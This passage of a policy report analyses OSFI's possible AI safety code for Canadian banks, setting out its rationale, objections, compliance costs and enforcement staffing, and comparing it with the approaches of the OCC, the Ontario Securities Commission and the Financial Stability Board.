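The forum also recommended kill switches, which let a firm shut down a trading program immediately. They make sense for a single firm with a faulty model. But if many firms used them at the same time, they would also shut down programs that were buying, and prices could fall further.

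## The proposed AI safety code for banks

OSFI is considering minimum standards for all banks. Controls that protect one bank don't necessarily protect the banks it deals with. On 7 October 2026, the day before the fall update, Routledge said at the Global Risk Institute's summit in Toronto that OSFI might develop an AI "safety code" for financial institutions, Chouiekh reported. OSFI had no draft and had not formally approved a timeline, but Routledge said consultation could begin as early as spring 2027.

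### How Routledge changed his mind

About a year earlier, Routledge had argued against such rules. Urosevic reports in *OSFI not thinking of touching AI regulation for now* that he told a Thomson Reuters conference, apparently in late 2025, that OSFI "would probably be acting too early" if it tried to regulate AI and might do more harm than good. He wanted boards and executives to work out how to use the technology. He also admitted that, without regulation, AI could create "unintended and unwanted risk concentrations". OSFI accepted that risk so that institutions could experiment.

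By October 2026 he was using the word "frightening". He attributed the change to models such as Mythos, which people could use for cyber attacks or other illicit activity, and to AI agents that operate with very little human oversight.

The two reasons call for different rules. Banks need better defences against attackers who have Mythos, even if they use no AI themselves. Banks that run their own agents also need limits on what those agents can do. Chouiekh describes the possible standards as covering how banks use AI, which would address the agents but not the attackers. Routledge's stated aim of a "minimum level of safety or resilience" across the system is broad enough to cover both. A code limited to banks' own AI would leave out much of what OSFI warned about the next day.

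OSFI advertised a public conversation with Routledge in Toronto on 27 October, titled "The Regulator's View on Enterprise AI in Canadian Finance", but its notice didn't mention a code. In *Taking on risk in perilous times*, McIntyre (2026) reports that Routledge said on 2 November to expect more regulation of AI. OSFI didn't mention AI in its notice of his 8 December speech or in its announcement that day of a new risk appetite statement.

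### What a code might look like

OSFI has no established type of document called a code. The federal government has a voluntary code of conduct on AI, which the *OSFI-FCAC Risk Report* lists among the government's AI guidance that applies to finance. Banks therefore can't tell from the word "code" whether they would have to comply, though "minimum standards" sounds firmer. The code would most likely be a guideline, because OSFI normally consults on guidelines and can issue them without new legislation. A bank that missed the standard would then face closer supervision but would not, for that reason alone, be breaking the law.

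A guideline can also be vague. The law firm Torkin Manes' *OSFI’s New Guideline for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Management* notes that Guideline E-23, on model risk, is principles-based. A code written the same way might add little. To set a real minimum, OSFI would have to state some requirements precisely enough for an examiner to find that a bank had failed to meet them. The right-hand column below illustrates what such requirements could be, though OSFI has proposed none of them.

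| Subject | What OSFI suggests now | What a minimum standard could say |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' access | Give each agent its own identity | No agent may use a shared account |
| Software flaws | Test and install patches faster | Repair critical flaws in internet-facing systems within a set number of days |
| Supplier failure | Prepare manual fallbacks | Restore critical services within a set number of hours without the supplier, and prove it every year |
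| Human oversight | Keep a person accountable for high-impact decisions | Reviewers must catch a set share of errors planted in test files |

The standards in the first two rows prescribe a method or a deadline, which is easy to check. Those in the last two prescribe a result and let the bank choose the method. These are harder to check, but would probably remain useful longer as technology changes.

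A code could also take years to arrive. The law firm Blakes' *OSFI releases final Guideline E-23 for model risk management and AI use* dates the draft of that guideline to 2024. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, at least 28 months after the draft. On the same schedule, a code that went to consultation in April 2027 would take effect in August 2029 at the earliest. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, AI's cyber capabilities would double about six times in those 28 months, a roughly sixtyfold increase.

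OSFI can move faster than that. Much of E-23's schedule was time for institutions to prepare, and OSFI could shorten that period. It could also put the most urgent items in a regulatory notice, which needs no consultation, and leave the rest for later.

### Why a minimum could help

According to Chouiekh, Routledge said that Canada's banks are broadly but not equally ready for the dangers of AI, and that he wants to reduce the chance that a weakness at one bank spreads to the others. His argument is strong because the weakest members of a connected system can account for most of the danger.

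Suppose ten banks share a network, and a break-in at any one of them could spread to the rest. Eight well-defended banks each have a 1% chance of a break-in this year, and two weaker banks each have a 10% chance. If the break-ins are independent:

chance of at least one break-in = 1 − (0.99⁸ × 0.90²) ≈ 25%

| Change | Chance of at least one break-in |
|---|---|
| No change | 25% |
| The eight strong banks halve their risk to 0.5% | 22% |
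| The two weak banks cut their risk to 3% | 13% |

Improving the two weak banks helps far more than improving the other eight. This example uses invented numbers and treats a break-in at any bank as equally likely to spread. In reality, a badly defended small trust company with few connections may not endanger anyone else, while a large bank with excellent defences may still pose more danger than all the small ones. So the argument supports a minimum standard for institutions that others depend on, but is weaker for the rest.

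Routledge did not say which banks are behind or how far behind they are. OSFI and FCAC had earlier described institutions' approaches to managing AI risk as diverse, which is consistent with his account, although approaches can differ without some being weaker than others.

A bank also has less reason to protect other banks than itself. If a $10 million improvement would save a bank $6 million in expected losses and save other banks another $20 million, it is worth making for the system but not for the bank. A bulletin leaves the decision with the bank, which may still decide against the improvement. A minimum standard gives the bank and its competitors a further reason to make it.

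Small institutions might also benefit. A large AI supplier can easily ignore a small insurer's request for test results. The supplier would have a better reason to produce them if every federally regulated institution in Canada needed the same results, though the largest AI developers might still decide that the Canadian market was too small to justify the effort.

### The objections

Chouiekh's report quotes no opponents of the code, and there is little to oppose yet because OSFI has not yet published a draft. Most of the available objections come from discussions of other topics.

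OSFI itself supplied one in July, when it told Reuters that its approach was technology-neutral. If its guidelines already cover access, suppliers, resilience and models for any technology, a separate AI code may repeat or even contradict them. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) makes a similar case in the United States. Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules but that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely.

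This argument is persuasive about coverage, since it is hard to think of an AI failure at a bank that would fall outside all of OSFI's guidelines. But the guidelines mostly let each bank decide how much to do, and Routledge complains that banks reach different answers. OSFI could fix that without writing an AI code, by adding a few precise requirements to B-13, its guideline on technology and cyber risk. That might be better, since a bank's defences against an attacker shouldn't depend on whether the attacker used AI.

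Routledge's remarks at the Thomson Reuters conference, where he worried about acting too early, are still the best source for the objection about timing. Fixed rules for a fast-changing technology can do harm as well as go out of date. Suppose OSFI had required in 2025 that a person approve any decision to disconnect a payment system. The rule would have seemed prudent, but it could be dangerous if the person with authority were asleep while software that moves between systems in minutes was attacking the bank.

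He did not answer this in his October remarks. He said the dangers had grown, which makes waiting riskier, but faster change also makes it harder to write a rule that lasts. OSFI could reduce the problem by setting standards for results and committing to review any number in the code every year.

The third objection is cost, which small institutions have complained about for a long time. In OSFI's *Deposit-Taking Institutions Sector Consultation (DTISC) 2015-2016*, some participants said that compliance had become excessive for smaller institutions, limited their ability to expand and was leading certain firms to consider leaving Canada. Those complaints weren't about AI, and firms have an obvious interest in making them. But the reasoning behind them is sound, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't shrink with the size of the firm.

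If a code required every institution to hire a few specialists and pay for an annual outside test, it might cost each one $1.5 million a year. That would be 0.03% of profit for a bank that earns $5 billion a year, but 15% for a new lender that earns $10 million. A lender that has yet to make a profit would have to raise the money from investors. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Rethinking Prudential Rules to Strengthen Canada’s Economy Through Improved Business Lending* reports that smaller institutions, which use OSFI's standard formula, already face materially higher capital charges on equivalent loans than large banks that use their own models.

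A code that raised OSFI's minimum standards could also make banks more alike. If the easiest way to comply were to buy one popular monitoring product, many banks would buy it. They would then share another supplier, and a flaw in its product would expose all of them.

### OSFI's push for competition

OSFI is considering stricter rules for AI while it loosens others. Routledge argued for loosening rules in his September 2025 speech, noting that no Canadian deposit-taking institution had failed since 1996, compared with more than 500 in the United States. OSFI's text adds that an international catalogue of 547 insurer failures lists only seven in Canada since 2000. (Investment Executive reported the 547 as American failures, which makes the contrast look larger.) Routledge concluded that OSFI could accept more risk from new entrants.

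The bank comparison exaggerates the difference, because the United States has thousands of banks and Canada has fewer than a hundred. Still, going three decades without a failure is remarkable, and it may mean that OSFI has kept out some firms that deserved a chance.

According to the law firm Fasken's *Changes to Canada's bank regulatory environment to promote efficiency and competition* (2026), Routledge said in December 2025 that OSFI would shift the risk appetite in its approvals unit to bring in credit unions and "innovators". In June 2026, OSFI launched a faster approval process for certain new entrants (OSFI, 2026). In a September 2026 speech, Routledge said OSFI would also look at easing capital requirements for smaller lenders.

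He explained his thinking further on 2 November. McIntyre reported that Canada's banks had come through the American bank failures of 2023 so well that OSFI began to wonder whether it had required too much protection and held back growth and competition. He expects some firms to lose to better ones and thinks that is how a market is supposed to work.

In the statement of risk appetite that followed in December, OSFI says it is prepared to accept "well-understood risks" that support innovation, new entrants and stronger competition. It promises to treat new entrants in proportion to their size, complexity, risk and potential impact on the system. It also says that resilience doesn't require eliminating all risk.

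Much could depend on the phrase "well-understood" in OSFI's test. OSFI has decades of data on what happens when a small lender makes bad mortgages but almost none on what happens when AI agents run a bank's operations, and the behaviour of the underlying models can change with each update. Frontier AI is therefore a poor candidate for extra tolerance under that test, at least until supervisors have more experience with it.

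### Whether both policies can work

A minimum standard for AI is compatible with a greater tolerance for failure if the standard deals mainly with harm to other institutions.

The first lender uses AI that approves mortgages too readily. Borrowers default, and the lender loses $200 million and fails. Deposit insurance repays its insured customers, its shareholders lose their money, and competitors take over its business. Routledge says the system can survive this kind of failure.

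The second lender gives an AI agent access to a payment connection shared with ten other banks. An intruder hijacks the agent and uses it to send thousands of false instructions. The other banks cut the connection to protect themselves, and millions of people can't pay their bills for a day. The second lender may lose far less than $200 million and stay in business, but it does more damage to everyone else than the first lender does.

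OSFI could leave most of the first lender's choices to its owners and still set strict limits on the second lender's agent. Those limits would also make it safer to tolerate failures. Routledge's condition in November was that failures be rare and "inexpansive", which presumably means contained, and a code that stopped trouble from spreading would help to meet it. The C.D. Howe Institute similarly argues that supervisors can be less conservative before an institution fails if the authorities can handle the failure well.

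The distinction does not hold when firms share a model. If six lenders rent the mortgage AI that ruined the first one, all six may make the same bad loans in the same year. Each collapse would look like an ordinary business failure, but six at once would not be rare or contained. OSFI would need to know which models institutions share to decide which failures were safe to allow.

Treating entrants in proportion to their size also conflicts with setting one minimum for everyone. A new lender with 20 employees can't run the same security operation as Royal Bank. OSFI could require the same result from both but ask the small lender for less paperwork, or it could base the requirements on which systems an institution's AI can access. The second approach seems fairer. A small lender whose agent only sorts documents would have few requirements to meet, but one whose agent could send payments into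 a shared network would have to meet the full standard.

Some entrants would then find the full standard too expensive. They could give up the risky use of AI, rent a safer service or stay out of the market. Each of those outcomes would reduce competition a little. Since OSFI puts resilience above competition, it should accept that loss where the danger to other banks is real, but be wary of a code that imposes it where the danger is small.

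### What other regulators have chosen

The OCC, the American supervisor of national banks, took a different approach in the framework it issued on 4 November 2026. The framework covers everyday uses of AI, such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, and sorts examiners' questions into six areas. It also covers AI agents and the controls on them, according to Jaeger (2026), in *OCC gives examiners a six-pillar playbook for bank super intelligence use*. But the OCC set no new supervisory expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. Examiners aren't supposed to treat AI as a separate category of risk or require a bank to define a separate risk appetite for it.

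The American approach is close to the opposite of a stand-alone safety code. The OCC's reasoning has some force, because a bad AI loan decision is a credit problem, a hijacked agent is a security problem, and a bank that gives both to an "AI risk" department may handle neither well. But the approach sets no minimum standard, so two examiners could ask the same questions at two banks and accept very different answers.

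The Ontario Securities Commission, which regulates investment firms and markets in the province, is waiting to see whether existing securities rules are enough. Its chief executive, Grant Vingoe, said at the same event as Routledge on 2 November that those rules already require human supervision and other risk controls. McIntyre reports that Vingoe is open to more requirements if those prove insufficient but doesn't "want to intervene too early", which is almost the same thing Routledge had said a year before.

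The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its own framework in October to help institutions strengthen their AI governance, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The Board can't require banks to follow it, but the framework still matters in Canada because Routledge said a safety code would probably build on OSFI's work with the Board and on the industry forum that produced the AGILE framework.

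| Authority | Measure | Force | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSFI | Safety code, under consideration | Undecided; described as minimum standards | A minimum level of safety or resilience |
| OCC, United States | Framework for examiners, November 2026 | No new expectations for banks | Six areas of questions, with controls that depend on the consequences of failure |
| Ontario Securities Commission | Existing securities rules | Binding, but not specific to AI | Human supervision and other risk controls |
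| Financial Stability Board | Framework for institutions, October 2026 | Not binding | Twelve steps for AI governance |

If OSFI goes ahead with a firm minimum, it will be stricter than the other three, at least on paper. TD and BMO own American national banks, so the same AI agent could have to meet a fixed standard in Canada and face examiners' questions in the United States. A large bank would probably apply the stricter standard everywhere to avoid building the agent twice, but it might also launch new tools in the United States before Canada.

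### Who would check compliance

OSFI would need staff who could tell whether a bank had met the code. Routledge told reporters that OSFI has enough staff overall but needs more specialised expertise, and that it plans to prioritise hiring people with experience in emerging risks, particularly AI and digital technology.

This will be difficult while federal agencies are under pressure to cap their headcount. Under a cap, each AI specialist takes a position that OSFI could have used to fill another gap. About a week before Routledge spoke, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, downgraded its rating of Canada's supervision of financial institutions to "partially compliant". Routledge defended OSFI's record in this area, but the downgrade makes it harder for him to move staff out of it.

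The shortage isn't new. When OSFI (2019) consulted institutions, cyber risk and emerging technology were among the priorities they suggested most often, and some of those consulted doubted that OSFI could compete for staff. AI has presumably made the shortage worse, since banks and AI companies want the same specialists and can usually pay more.

The number of AI specialists at OSFI limits how often it can examine each institution. If it had 20 specialists and each could examine four institutions thoroughly in a year, examining 400 would take five years. It would make sense to visit the largest banks every year and most others rarely, but then OSFI would see the least of the small institutions that are probably furthest behind.

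The code's design affects how many specialists OSFI needs. Almost any examiner can check whether an agent has its own account, but judging whether a bank could restore its payments without its AI supplier takes someone who understands the systems well enough to question the bank's answer. OSFI is least equipped to enforce standards that require this kind of judgment, which are also the ones that would stay useful longest.

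OSFI may get some help from AI itself. Urosevic reports that it first blocked its staff from public AI tools to protect the confidential information it holds, then acquired models that it runs internally and has been testing them with particular supervisory teams. The OCC also used AI to help prepare its framework for examiners. Such tools could compare hundreds of banks' policies and identify what each one lacks, which would free specialists for harder work. They are less suited to judging whether a bank's own AI is safe. Two language models can easily make the same mistake, so an examiner who relied on one might miss the same error the bank missed.
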